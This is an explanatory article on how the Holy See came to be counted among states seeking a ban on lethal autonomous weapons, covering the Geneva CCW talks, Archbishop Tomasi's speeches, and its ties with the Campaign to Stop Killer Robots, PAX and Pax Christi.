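# The Holy See and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

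## Who are the Holy See, the Campaign and the Catholic peace groups?

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that has worked since 2013 for a treaty against weapons that can select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, has spoken about these weapons at UN meetings since 2013, and the Campaign has counted it among the states that want a ban since 2014. Catholic peace organisations have also campaigned on the issue, and PAX, a Dutch group with partly Catholic roots, helped found the Campaign. Most of the diplomacy has taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of arms.

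Campaigners speak of "killer robots" or "fully autonomous weapons". Diplomats say "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, and have long disagreed about what the phrase covers. Mary Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014), the Campaign's record of the first Geneva meeting, shows how widely delegations differed at the start. Norway had in mind systems that search for, identify and attack targets without meaningful human control. France thought it was too early to draft a definition but wanted to exclude existing automated and remotely controlled systems. The US delegation objected that weapons do not make decisions, because people set the criteria and the machine matches its inputs against them.

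"Meaningful human control" is the demand that a person exercise real judgement over each use of force, not just formally approve what a machine has selected. Most of the states that spoke in 2014 endorsed some version of it. The United States kept to the looser wording of its own Defense Department policy, "appropriate" levels of human judgement.

The proposed remedies differ in strength. A preemptive ban prohibits a weapon before it comes into general use. A moratorium only halts development or use while states negotiate a treaty. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who told the 2014 meeting that a ban would be premature, was willing to support a moratorium. Under a two-tier approach, a treaty prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. In September 2023, Caribbean governments called for a prohibition on uncontrollable systems and on those that target people, with rules for the others.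 They wanted a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it. A political declaration, such as the one the United States announced in February 2023 on military AI, creates no such obligation.

### The Holy See

International lawyers distinguish between "the Vatican" and "the Holy See", though newspapers use the names interchangeably. Vatican City is a small territory in Rome that became a state in 1929, when the Holy See and Italy signed the Lateran Treaty. The Holy See is the pope's authority as head of the Church, together with the offices through which he governs. It is far older than Vatican City. The Holy See Mission's *Our History* traces the Holy See's diplomacy back to the fourth century and calls Vatican City "almost a pedestal" for this larger authority. Ambassadors present their credentials to the Holy See, which has full diplomatic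 relations with 183 countries and signs treaties in its own name, or on behalf of Vatican City where the territory is concerned.

Whether that makes it a state is disputed. The legal scholar Cedric Ryngaert, in *The Legal Status of the Holy See*, argues that it does not, because its remit is spiritual and worldwide and it can act internationally without any territory. Popes continued to exchange envoys after 1870, when they had lost the Papal States and Vatican City did not yet exist. Ryngaert classes the Holy See as a legal person of its own kind and Vatican City as an ordinary state. The UN General Assembly, however, called the Holy See an "Observer State" in a 2004 resolution, which the mission reproduces in *The Status of the Holy See at the United Nations*. The dispute has little practical effect on arms control, because the Holy See can join treaties as a state does, and it has joined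 many.

However, its standing differs from one forum to another. At the UN it has been a permanent observer since 6 April 1964, by its own choice, because it says it wants to stay neutral in political disputes. Under the 2004 resolution its diplomats can speak in the General Assembly's general debate, reply to other speakers and circulate official documents, but they cannot vote or put forward candidates. The Holy See therefore had no vote when the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5. Readers have to look for its position in its statements rather than in voting tables.

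The Holy See is a full party to the CCW, with the same standing as Russia or the United States. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' list, *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, includes it among 128 parties. Because the parties decide by consensus, an objection from the Holy See could in principle block a decision.

The Holy See has no army in any ordinary sense. Its closest equivalent is the Pontifical Swiss Guard, a volunteer corps with a minimum age of 19, as the Holy See noted in its *Reservations and Declarations* to a UN protocol on children in armed conflict. A government can join the CCW without having an arsenal, and the Holy See (2005) wrote that it did so on 16 June 1997 to "renew its encouragement to the International Community". According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Holy See*, it also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1971, the Chemical Weapons Convention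 in 1999 and the Biological Weapons Convention in 2002, although it had none of the weapons they cover.

Its diplomats see this as part of their job. In *The Holy See Celebrates 54 Years as Permanent Observer*, the mission lists the prevention of war among four concerns that Catholic social teaching shares with the UN Charter. Elsewhere it suggests, flatteringly, that governments seek out the Holy See for "orientation and spiritual inspiration", since they can hardly expect material aid. A sceptic would say that a ban is easy to support for a government with nothing to give up. That is partly fair, but the Holy See also has no arms industry or military programme to protect when it speaks. Any influence it has comes from persuasion and from the Catholics who live and vote in countries that do have armies.

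### The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

The Campaign launched in London in April 2013, five months after Human Rights Watch, a rights organisation based in New York, published *Losing Humanity*, the first in-depth report on fully autonomous weapons by a non-profit group. The Campaign's founders included Human Rights Watch, the British group Article 36, Mines Action Canada, the Nobel Women's Initiative, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (an association of academics) and the organisation now called PAX. Several had campaigned for the treaties against landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). Sympathetic governments negotiated both treaties outside the CCW after talks inside it produced less than they wanted.

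Wareham, the coalition's first coordinator, worked for Human Rights Watch, which also wrote much of the early research. The Campaign brought 40 people from a dozen member organisations to the first Geneva meeting, where they held daily side events, made statements in the plenary and questioned the experts. The coalition has grown a good deal since, and *The story so far*, a timeline from Stop Killer Robots (the shorter name the Campaign now uses), put its membership in 2024 at over 250 organisations in more than 70 countries. It has an executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, and a research arm, Automated Decision Research, which tracks what each government has said about the weapons.

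The Campaign's founding demand was a preemptive ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. The bans on development and production matter as much as the ban on use, because a ban on use alone would let states design, build and stockpile the weapons, and only their promise would then prevent deployment.

The Holy See is not a member of the Campaign, whose members are non-governmental organisations. For this purpose, the Holy See is a government, one of those that the Campaign lobbies and whose positions it records. Wareham's report groups the Holy See's interventions with those of Ecuador, Egypt and other countries, and lists the Campaign's own delegation in a separate annex. When the Campaign lists the Holy See as a supporter of a ban, it is interpreting the Holy See's statements. The listing does not mean that the Holy See has signed up to the Campaign's platform.

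### Pax Christi International and PAX

Pax Christi, Latin for "peace of Christ", began in France in 1945 as a movement to reconcile French and German Catholics. It grew into Pax Christi International, a network with national sections and member organisations on several continents and a secretariat in Brussels. Lay people and bishops lead it together. The network is Catholic but is not an office of the Holy See. It has no seat among the states in the CCW, and its statements do not commit the pope or his diplomats.

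PAX is a Dutch peace organisation based in Utrecht. In the 2000s the Dutch section of Pax Christi combined its work with that of the Interchurch Peace Council (IKV in Dutch), which Protestant and Catholic churches in the Netherlands had set up in the 1960s. The joint body was called IKV Pax Christi until 2014, when it became PAX. Its background is therefore as much ecumenical as Catholic, and it is still the Dutch member of Pax Christi International.

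The change of name explains much of the confusion. When the Campaign launched, the Dutch founder still had "Pax Christi" in its name, and a reader of the early documents could easily mistake it for the international movement. Frank Slijper of PAX, writing from Geneva in May 2014, described his organisation as a "founding member" of the Campaign. That description applies to PAX, not to Pax Christi International. The two have cooperated, and Pax Christi International has spoken about autonomous weapons in its own name, but a position taken by PAX is not automatically that of the wider movement, let alone of the Church. PAX addressed the opening session in 2014 as one of several non-governmental organisations, on the same day that the Holy See spoke as a government.

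### The talks in Geneva

The CCW dates from 1980. Its full title refers to weapons that are "excessively injurious" or have "indiscriminate effects". The main text is a framework, and the prohibitions are in five separate protocols on subjects such as mines and incendiary weapons. Any party may propose another. UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* singles out Protocol IV, of 1995, as a case of states banning a weapon before anyone had used it. The protocol prohibits lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. It entered into force on 30 July 1998, according to vLex's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions*, and the Holy See had accepted it the year before.

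The laser protocol, which campaigners often cite, shows that the CCW can produce a preemptive ban, but it is an imperfect model for autonomous weapons. The 1995 negotiators had to describe one kind of device with one intended effect, whereas autonomy is a property that many different weapons can have to varying degrees. The US delegation made much the same point in 2014, when it warned that there were "no clean dividing lines".

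The CCW took up autonomous weapons quickly. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on them to the Human Rights Council. That November the CCW's parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts, which representatives of 86 governments attended in May 2014. Two more informal meetings followed, and in 2017 the talks moved to a more formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts, which adopted eleven guiding principles in 2018 and 2019. In 2023 the parties told the group to draw up elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which postponed deciding whether the rules would be legally binding. The Dutch chair turned the work into a "rolling text", revised from session to session. In September 2025, 42 states declared it a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later the number had passed 70, according to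 Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

Under the consensus rule, however, one state can block a result no matter how many others support it. The practice can also lead to campaigners being excluded from discussions. Stop Killer Robots recounts that at the annual meeting of November 2022, after formal business had ended without agreement, Russia insisted that civil society leave, and the discussions continued without it. States party to the treaty, including the Holy See, do not risk being excluded in this way.

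This culminated in the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a legally binding agreement. According to AsiaOne's *UN-backed talks consider possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the Russian foreign ministry said the week before that it was "premature" to argue that the time for restrictions had come. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda, and that the United States then proposed five years of discussion on optional guidelines.

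The decisive changes came in the last few hours. Magnus Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the text on the screen through the night. At about two on Saturday morning it still read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "including prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three the first had become "elaborate" and the second had been removed. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. The meeting was closed, so his account of who objected to what depends on people inside. The result is not in doubt, and gives states until 2028 to elaborate an instrument whose legal force remains undecided.

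Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Any text that emerges will again need consensus before it can become a binding protocol.

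## How did the Holy See come to be counted among the states calling for a ban?

The Campaign listed the Holy See as a supporter of a ban because of a speech that Archbishop Silvano Tomasi gave in Geneva on 13 May 2014. Tomasi, the Holy See's permanent representative to the UN there, rejected autonomous weapons in the speech but did not ask governments to ban them. He explicitly asked for a prohibition in April 2015, so the Holy See belongs on the list, but the Campaign dated its call about a year too early.

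### The speeches of 2013 and 2014

Tomasi first raised the subject on 14 November 2013, at the annual meeting where the CCW's parties agreed to open talks. In *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones* (Tomasi, 2013), he objected that pre-programmed systems cannot make moral judgements about life and death. He also backed the French presidency's proposal for a mandate "to start thinking about" the issue.

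Most of the speech was about armed drones, which people fly remotely. Tomasi spoke of large populations living in constant fear of strikes, and asked who bears responsibility when a pilot thousands of miles away breaks the law. He cited a study in which nearly 30 percent of drone pilots suffered burnout. He asked only for "great caution" on the automation of warfare in general, and when he spoke of restricting weapons he meant drones. The Campaign recorded the speech as the Holy See's first statement on the subject and did not count it as a call for a ban.

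In May 2014 he went much further. In the text published in Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014), he asked whether well-programmed machines could "truly replace humans in decisions over life and death", and answered no. Humans "must not be taken out of the loop", he said, and meaningful human intervention "must always be present". He added that programming a weapon to obey the laws of war, "even if possible, is not sufficient", because human beings would still have no meaningful part in the decision to kill.

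Only towards the end did he turn to what governments should do. He wanted "a multilateral approach to questioning the development and implementation" of the weapons. He added that it was "imperative to act before the technology" advanced and spread, as governments had done with the protocol on blinding lasers. In closing he asked delegates to recognise four things:

- Meaningful human involvement is essential in decisions about life and death.
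- Machines can never replace human moral reasoning.
- Development of the weapons will lead to their spread.
- Building weapons that remove people from lethal decisions is short-sighted.

All four are judgements about the weapons, not measures that states could adopt. The word "ban" does not appear in the text, and "prohibitions" appears only in the full title of the CCW. Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi* (2014), a news item from the same day, introduced the speech as an expression of concern about the "dehumanization of warfare".

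### Did Tomasi call for a ban in 2014?

The Campaign counted the Holy See as having called for a ban. In her report on the meeting, published that September, Wareham wrote that Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan had "explicitly called for a ban" in the opening debate. Cuba became the fifth on the last day. But her summary of Tomasi's speech, in an annex, contains no such call. The closest it comes is his remark about blinding lasers. The Campaign kept the classification, and its *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2020) lists the Holy See as the fourth state to call for a ban, on 13 May 2014.

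This entry is unusual compared with Wareham's summaries of other delegations' remarks at the same meeting. The dates in the last column come from the Campaign's 2020 list.

| Delegation | What its diplomats asked for or said in May 2014 | Date of ban call, according to the Campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | A preemptive ban through a new CCW protocol, and an immediate moratorium | 30 May 2013 |
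| Ecuador | A protocol prohibiting design and use | 13 May 2014 |
| Egypt | Talks that lead to a prohibition, with a moratorium | 13 May 2014 |
| Holy See | Humans in the loop, and early action as with blinding lasers | 13 May 2014 |
| Cuba | A legally binding framework to prohibit the weapons before anyone uses them | 16 May 2014 |
| Austria | A freeze on current programmes, and no new ones | 9 April 2018 |
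| Germany | "We cannot take humans out of the loop" | Not on the list |

Pakistan, Ecuador, Egypt and Cuba each said they wanted a prohibition. Tomasi did not, and his words on human control were close to Germany's. Sweden also told the meeting that humans should never be out of the loop, but the Campaign included neither Germany nor Sweden in its list of states calling for a ban. Austria asked for something more concrete than Tomasi had, but the Campaign did not add it to the list until four years later.

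The reference to blinding lasers does not by itself explain why the Campaign listed the Holy See, because the Campaign did not treat the same reference as enough in China's case. According to Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots*, an August 2020 survey of the positions of 97 countries, China cited the blinding lasers precedent in December 2016 and said it wanted precautionary measures. The Campaign added China only in April 2018, after Chinese diplomats had called for a ban.

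There is still a reasonable case for the Campaign's reading. The precedent Tomasi chose is a ban, and he did not mention the CCW protocols that mainly restrict how armies use a weapon, such as the one on incendiary weapons. His objection also leaves little room for an acceptable version of the technology. He said that autonomous weapons, like any others, must pass an examination under the laws of war, but that passing it requires human qualities they "inherently lack". If the weapons can never pass, and a person must always intervene, a prohibition looks like the natural conclusion.

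Wareham made a similar inference in her report on the 2015 meeting. She wrote that a ban on weapons without meaningful human control is a negative obligation and a requirement to keep such control is a positive one, "but the result is the same". But most of the states that spoke in 2014 stressed human control, so if that amounted to calling for a ban, the Campaign's list should have been several times longer. A government can also believe that people must control weapons and still not want a treaty. France and Germany both spoke of the need for human control, and later proposed only a political declaration.

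Tomasi may have said more aloud than he had written down. The UN posted audio of the meeting, and Wareham worked partly from notes that she and her colleagues took in the room. However, her quotations differ only trivially from the published text, as when she has him warning of a change in the "direction" of warfare where the text has "nature". Human Rights Watch cites a sound recording for Cuba's call on 16 May but the written text for the Holy See's, which suggests its researchers were not relying on anything he added while speaking.

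"Explicitly" was therefore the wrong word. Tomasi had condemned the weapons and pointed to a ban as a model, and the Campaign inferred that he was calling for a ban on these weapons. This mattered more in 2014 than it would later, because the list had only five entries and one of them was doubtful.

Tomasi had an early opportunity to clear up the question on 13 November 2014, when he spoke at the CCW's annual meeting two months after Wareham's report appeared. In his *Statement of the Holy See at the Meeting of the States Parties* (Tomasi, 2014), he said that the Holy See had already stated its position in May and that he would not repeat it. He asked the parties to renew the mandate for talks, and hoped that deeper reflection would lead "eventually to a decision to enact the indispensable measures". He did not name the measures, and he neither confirmed nor disputed the Campaign's description.

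### The call to prohibit in April 2015

Tomasi called for a prohibition at the second meeting of experts. In the speech, which Vatican Radio published in April 2015, he concluded that "it is wise to prohibit" robotic weapons that have lethal capacity and "escape effective human control". He then referred to "the prohibition we advocate", which makes clear that he was stating the Holy See's policy. Most of the speech gave the ethical reasons for this conclusion, and his delegation promised a longer paper on them.

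He also limited the demand, saying that the prohibition was "not so much concerned with the autonomy of these systems" as with the combination of lethal capacity and a possible loss of human control. On this view, it would not cover a mine-clearing robot, however autonomous, or an armed robot under effective human control.

This fits Human Rights Watch's definition of a ban well: "banning fully autonomous weapons means prohibiting weapons systems that lack meaningful human control". Tomasi said "effective" where campaigners usually say "meaningful", but the Campaign treated the two words as near equivalents when it counted references to human control at the same meeting. Like Tomasi, Human Rights Watch objects to the absence of human control, and it would not prohibit a weapon that has autonomous functions but stays under meaningful human control.

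The two formulas differ in marginal cases. Tomasi's covers only lethal systems, so it might exclude a weapon that wounds people or destroys equipment, while the Human Rights Watch definition has no such limit. But his is also wider in one respect, because he objected to the *possibility* of losing control as well as to its absence. Earlier in the speech he had said that no program, however sophisticated, can guarantee that an armed robot will never do something its user has forbidden, and that such systems are vulnerable to bugs and hacking. Taken literally, those objections would apply to many weapons that a person supervises. He probably did not intend to go that far, but he did not say how large a risk would be unacceptable.

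In April 2018, China's diplomats called for a ban, then explained that they meant only the use of the weapons, not their development or production. The Campaign kept China on its list but added an asterisk, which the Holy See's entry does not have. Tomasi did not say in 2015 which activities a prohibition should cover, but he spoke of prohibiting the systems themselves, and in 2014 he had objected to their development as well as their use. It is fair to read him as wanting more than a ban on use.

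*Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes* (Morley, 2015), a report for the Arms Control Association from outside the Campaign, also placed the Holy See in a small group with Cuba, Ecuador and Pakistan that "continued to call for a ban". Wareham wrote that the same four had "again forcefully reiterated" their support. "Continued" and "again" are accurate for the other three states, but the Holy See's representative was asking for a prohibition at these talks for the first time.

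A year later, the Holy See stated its position in the title of an official working paper, "Elements Supporting the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems", dated 7 April 2016 (Caritas in Veritate Foundation, 2021). In its speech (*Permanent Observer*, 2016), the Holy See presented the paper as a response to the chair of the talks, who had encouraged delegations to state their positions before a possible decision that December. Since then, it has been accurate to count the Holy See among the states calling for a ban, however one interprets the 2014 speech.

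### How campaigners compiled the lists

The Campaign and Human Rights Watch relied on what governments had said publicly in multilateral meetings, mainly the CCW talks, the UN General Assembly and the Human Rights Council. They used written statements, audio recordings and their own notes. No government had to sign anything or approve its entry.

The number of states supporting a ban grew from 5 in May 2014 to 30 in March 2020. Human Rights Watch (2021) listed 31 in August 2021, with Kazakhstan the only addition. These totals include states that had called for a ban at any point since 2013, and a single remark could be enough. Bolivia made its only comment on the subject in April 2015 and was still listed six years later. China also stayed on the list although, according to the 2020 survey, it had not explicitly repeated its call for a treaty.

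The Holy See was not the only borderline case whose classification depended on how campaigners weighed its words. The survey dates Colombia's support to April 2018, when Colombia called for a treaty to retain meaningful human control. Luxembourg asked in March 2019 for a legally binding instrument with a positive obligation to maintain human control, and Sri Lanka made a similar proposal that October, but neither is among the 30. Germany's foreign minister called for a ban in September 2018, but Germany is missing too, apparently because its officials would not support treaty negotiations.

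The Holy See's entry in the 2020 survey is short. Human Rights Watch describes the Holy See's ethical concerns of November 2013, dates its call for a prohibition to May 2014, and mentions the laser precedent. It adds that the Holy See submitted a ten-page paper on its ethical objections in April 2015 and took part in every CCW meeting on the subject from 2014 to 2019. Human Rights Watch reached a defensible conclusion, but from the weakest of the available texts. The entry leaves out Tomasi's actual call to prohibit in 2015 and uses the 2016 paper, which has "prohibition" in its title, only to define the weapons.

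The survey's agreement with the Campaign's list adds little, because Wareham wrote the survey while she was coordinating the Campaign. *A Compilation of Materials Apparently Reflective of States' Views* (Lewis 2020), a Harvard Law School collection, gathers states' statements on the law governing military algorithms. It helps locate what governments said, but it does not sort them into supporters and opponents of a ban. Lewis and his contributors also used the 2020 survey and an earlier Campaign list to find documents, so the compilation cannot confirm the Campaign's classification or its date.

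The legal scholar Diego Mauri of the University of Florence offers better evidence for this general classification. He studied the Holy See's diplomatic statements together with Church teaching, and he treats its arguments as support for a ban. His work does not show, however, that Tomasi had already asked for one in May 2014.

### From counting ban supporters to counting treaty supporters

Campaigners now quote a much larger figure. In May 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) put the number of states in favour of a legally binding instrument at 130. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 31, because the older lists counted only states that wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons. The 130 include any state that supports an instrument "prohibiting *or* regulating" autonomous weapons, which a government can do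 without wanting to ban all of them.

South Africa, for example, has called since April 2018 for a legally binding instrument to regulate the weapons, which was not enough for the list of ban supporters but meets the newer test. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 125 states, called in March 2018 for an instrument containing both "prohibitions and regulations". The Campaign welcomed this call in its 2020 list but did not add the members individually, instead encouraging them to make national statements.

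The change followed a shift in what campaigners were asking for. In the press release that included the 2021 list of 31, Human Rights Watch urged governments to negotiate a treaty "to prohibit and restrict" autonomous weapons. Many countries had by then proposed a two-tier treaty, and campaigners moved towards the same approach. A tally of states that wanted a ban was no longer a good measure of support for the treaty campaigners wanted.

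The Campaign's research arm, Automated Decision Research, dates from 2021, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Research and monitoring*, and uses the newer test. In April 2025 its monitor listed 129 states in favour, 12 against and 54 undecided, according to *The Political Landscape* (2025). These total 195, the number of UN members plus the two observer states, the Holy See and Palestine. In its *Overview of Submissions UNSG report on autonomous weapons* (2024), Stop Killer Robots warned that short summaries cannot convey the full nuance of a state's position, and referred readers in doubt to the monitor's page for each state.

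The Holy See clearly meets the monitor's test, and its position does not have to be inferred from an analogy with lasers. *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (Zengarini, 2021) reports that in December 2021 the Holy See urged governments to step up their efforts towards a legally binding instrument. In August 2024 it told the expert group that it wanted "a solid legally binding instrument" and, in the meantime, an immediate moratorium. In New York on 22 May 2025, it said that it "strongly supports" an instrument prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons (Holy See, 2025).

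It has become harder to describe the Holy See simply as calling for a ban. *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Pope Leo XIV urged a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in October 2026. The following month, his diplomats submitted a more qualified proposal to the review conference. According to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), they asked for a moratorium and a binding instrument that would prohibit systems that select people as targets or could cause accidental casualties, and regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch had already changed its description. In 2020 it wrote that the Holy See had called for a prohibition, but its May 2026 article on Leo's first encyclical, a formal papal letter on Church teaching, refers to "years of appeals to regulate killer robots".

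## How have the Holy See, the Campaign and Catholic groups worked together?

The Holy See worked closely with campaigners on the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, and some of those campaigners later ran the Campaign. There is no record of similar joint work on autonomous weapons. Pax Christi International and PAX work with the Campaign as members, while the Holy See has pursued much the same goal separately. Campaigners often quote popes and Vatican diplomats, who seldom mention the Campaign.

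### Landmines and cluster munitions

Catholics helped to build the movement to ban landmines. Valcárcel Silvela's *La Convención sobre la prohibición de las minas antipersonales* describes Jesuits and religious sisters who joined the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in its early stages. The Holy See took part as a state, and Archbishop Jean-Louis Tauran signed the treaty for it in Ottawa on 4 December 1997. He called the signature a sign of "moral support" and invited hesitant countries to "review their position", according to *Holy See Signs Ban on Land Mines, Offers $100,000 to Victims* (1997), a report from the Vatican's news service, VIS.

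There is little evidence that the Holy See worked directly with the landmine campaigners. In Catholic Online's *Holy See Address on Antipersonnel Mines*, the Holy See's delegation refers to a 2003 monitoring report that the campaigners had presented. *The Church's call to put emerging technology at the service of humanity*, by the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales, credits the Holy See with "collaborating with non-governmental organisations" on enforcing the landmine ban. The bishops cite a 2004 message from Pope John Paul II but give no examples.

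The record on cluster munitions is much fuller. These weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many of the bombs don't explode until a civilian disturbs them. At the CCW's review conference in November 2006, the Holy See and five governments proposed negotiating a binding instrument. The proposal failed, and Norway took the issue outside the CCW, starting what became known as the Oslo Process. Landmine Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions* (2009) lists the Holy See in the Core Group that guided this process, with Norway, Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru. The Core Group revised the draft treaty between conferences. Campaigners in the Cluster Munition Coalition could attend the formal negotiations in Dublin as observers and lobby over the text.

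Tomasi led the Holy See's delegation in Dublin. In his opening speech, he recalled that non-governmental organisations had raised the issue for years "without success at first" (Tomasi, 2008, *Diplomatic Conference on Cluster Munitions*). He called a partnership of states, international bodies and these organisations "the secret to a common success". On the closing day, he named the Coalition among those with whom his delegation had shared a "spirit of partnership". The Holy See signed and ratified the treaty on 3 December 2008, one of four states to do both that day.

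In November 2008, the Holy See joined a group of states that rejected a draft CCW protocol on cluster munitions because it was weaker than the new treaty. Human Rights Watch (2008), which also opposed the draft, publicised the group's statement. Its arms director, Steve Goose, said the CCW effort was mostly "cover" for governments that would not ban the weapons.

Human Rights Watch co-chaired the Coalition. Wareham helped write the 2009 report, Goose was its final editor, and Mines Action Canada held the copyright. Human Rights Watch and Mines Action Canada later helped found the Campaign, which Wareham coordinated. She therefore knew the Holy See's record on cluster munitions when she heard Tomasi speak in 2014. This may have encouraged her to take his speech as a call for a ban, although no document shows this.

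The report's praise for the Holy See's "leading role" comes from campaigners who were pleased with the result, and it was Tomasi himself who described the Holy See's delegation as a "bridge" between groups of states. But the Holy See did belong to the Core Group, which gave it a practical reason to deal with campaigners. The main talks on autonomous weapons have stayed in the CCW, where the Holy See has had no comparable role in drafting a treaty.

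### The interfaith appeals

Religious groups issued three joint appeals on autonomous weapons between 2014 and 2023. The published lists of signatories do not include the Holy See or any Vatican office.

| Date | Organisers | Signatories | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | PAX, with Pax Christi International | More than 70 leaders and organisations at the launch | A ban on development, production and use |
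| February 2021 | Soka Gakkai International, Pax Christi Northern California and the World Council of Churches | 38 organisations by July 2021 | Meaningful human control and a preemptive ban |
| May 2023 | The Campaign's interfaith group | 15 organisations | A ban on weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and rules for others |

PAX (2014) described the first appeal, its *Interfaith Declaration in Support of a Ban on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, as part of the Campaign. PAX planned to launch it with Pax Christi International at the CCW's annual meeting on 13 November 2014, the same day Tomasi told the meeting that he would not restate his position. The signatories recalled that religious leaders had acted against landmines and cluster munitions. They warned of the danger to civilians and argued that nobody could be held accountable when an autonomous weapon killed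 unlawfully, and that leaders would go to war more readily if their own soldiers faced less risk.

Other members of the wider movement helped collect signatures. In *Religious leaders urge a ban on fully autonomous weapons*, the World Council of Churches, a fellowship of mainly Protestant and Orthodox churches, asked church leaders to sign before the April 2015 talks. Mines Action Canada asked religious leaders in Canada to do the same.

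Many senior Catholics signed PAX's *Interfaith Declaration in support of a Ban on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015). The May 2015 list of signatories includes Fouad Twal, the Latin patriarch of Jerusalem; Louis Raphael Sako, the Chaldean patriarch; bishops from several continents; and the heads of Rome-based orders such as the Redemptorists and the Marist Brothers. Seventeen national sections of Pax Christi also signed. These signatures show support high up in the Church, but patriarchs and superiors of orders do not speak for the Holy See in diplomacy.

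Pax Christi Northern California's two main partners in a 2021 interfaith appeal against killer robots were already in the Campaign. Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation, had joined in 2018 and the World Council of Churches in 2019. Soka Gakkai International's *SGI Joins Call for Ban on Killer Robots* (2021) reports that the appeal demanded a preemptive ban. According to Ekklesia (2021), the organisers warned that governments could use the weapons in policing and border control as well as in war. Soka Gakkai International's *Joint Interfaith Statement on Killer Robots* (2021) describes the appeal as "in support of the work of" the Campaign and lists Pax Christi groups in Australia, Flanders and the United States among its endorsers.

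The 2023 appeal came from inside the Campaign, as Pax Christi International noted that the signatories were members. The World Council of Churches' *Statement of the Inter-faith Group of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2023) traces the inter-faith group to a meeting in Costa Rica. Pax Christi International's *“Protect Us All” from this Threat to Humanity* (2023) calls the signatories "Fifteen Christian, Buddhist and Muslim organizations". This is a little loose, because the fifteen include the Campaign's branches in New Zealand and Hungary and the InterAgency Institute, which are not obviously religious bodies. The appeal's two-part demand also matches the Campaign's move towards a treaty of prohibitions and regulations. The appeal therefore shows how the Campaign's religious members explained its demands, but it is weak evidence of support from outside.

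The Holy See has its own channels for interfaith work. In July 2024, Pope Francis sent a message to religious leaders meeting in Hiroshima to discuss the ethics of AI. *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development*, published by the US bishops' conference (USCCB), reports that he asked them to push jointly for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. His request was close to what the Campaign's religious members wanted, but he made it independently of the Campaign.

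### Advocacy, events and publications in Geneva

Catholic campaigners and the Holy See's diplomats have often attended the same meetings. At the CCW's annual meeting in November 2015, Tony D'Costa of Pax Christi Ireland argued that Catholics had to be present "to change the world for the better". The *National Catholic Register* quotes him alongside Tomasi, Wareham and Goose, but the campaigners and the diplomats were working in parallel and on slightly different subjects. Wareham and Goose spoke about autonomous weapons, while the remarks quoted from the Holy See's diplomats concern explosive remnants of war and respect for humanitarian law in general. D'Costa had also campaigned at the CCW against cluster munitions, according to Insights' *Cluster bomb accord derailed after failing to meet humanitarian concerns*.

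Jonathan Frerichs, who had promoted the 2014 declaration for the World Council of Churches, later became Pax Christi International's disarmament representative at the UN in Geneva. In August 2021 he said that many organisations and governments agreed that nobody should hand life-and-death decisions to a machine, and that "the Holy See has said it as well as anybody". Sadowski (2021) reported the remark for Catholic News Service in *Push to ban ‘killer robots’ gets a boost from the Vatican*. Frerichs was praising an ally and did not describe any joint project with the Holy See's mission.

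PAX, which has partly Catholic roots, works more directly through the Campaign, a mostly secular coalition. Daan Kayser, its project leader on autonomous weapons, collected signatures for the interfaith declaration and warned in 2021 that facial recognition software can misread people of colour. In September 2025 his colleague Roos Boer delivered the Campaign's statement to the expert group in Geneva, according to PAX's *Machines should not decide on life and death* (2025).

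The Campaign has held events with both religious groups and governments, but there is no clear record of one held jointly with the Holy See's mission. On 27 August 2024, the World Council of Churches hosted an interfaith discussion during the expert group's session, with the Campaign's support. The Council's *Faith communities take a stand against lethal autonomous weapons* describes Christian, Muslim, Buddhist and Bahá'í speakers and 40 participants, but names nobody from the Holy See. The diplomats the Campaign invited to join a panel in March 2026 came from Austria, Pakistan and Brazil, according to the flyer for Stop Killer Robots' *Inflection Point at the CCW* (2026).

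In July 2026 the Vatican hosted an assembly of Nobel laureates, AI researchers, activists and religious leaders near Rome. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) describes it as an outgrowth of Leo's encyclical, and Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reports that leaders of international peace organisations attended. The Holy See is clearly willing to work with civil society on military technology, but the assembly's declaration dealt with AI and nuclear weapons, a cause related to the Campaign's but separate from it.

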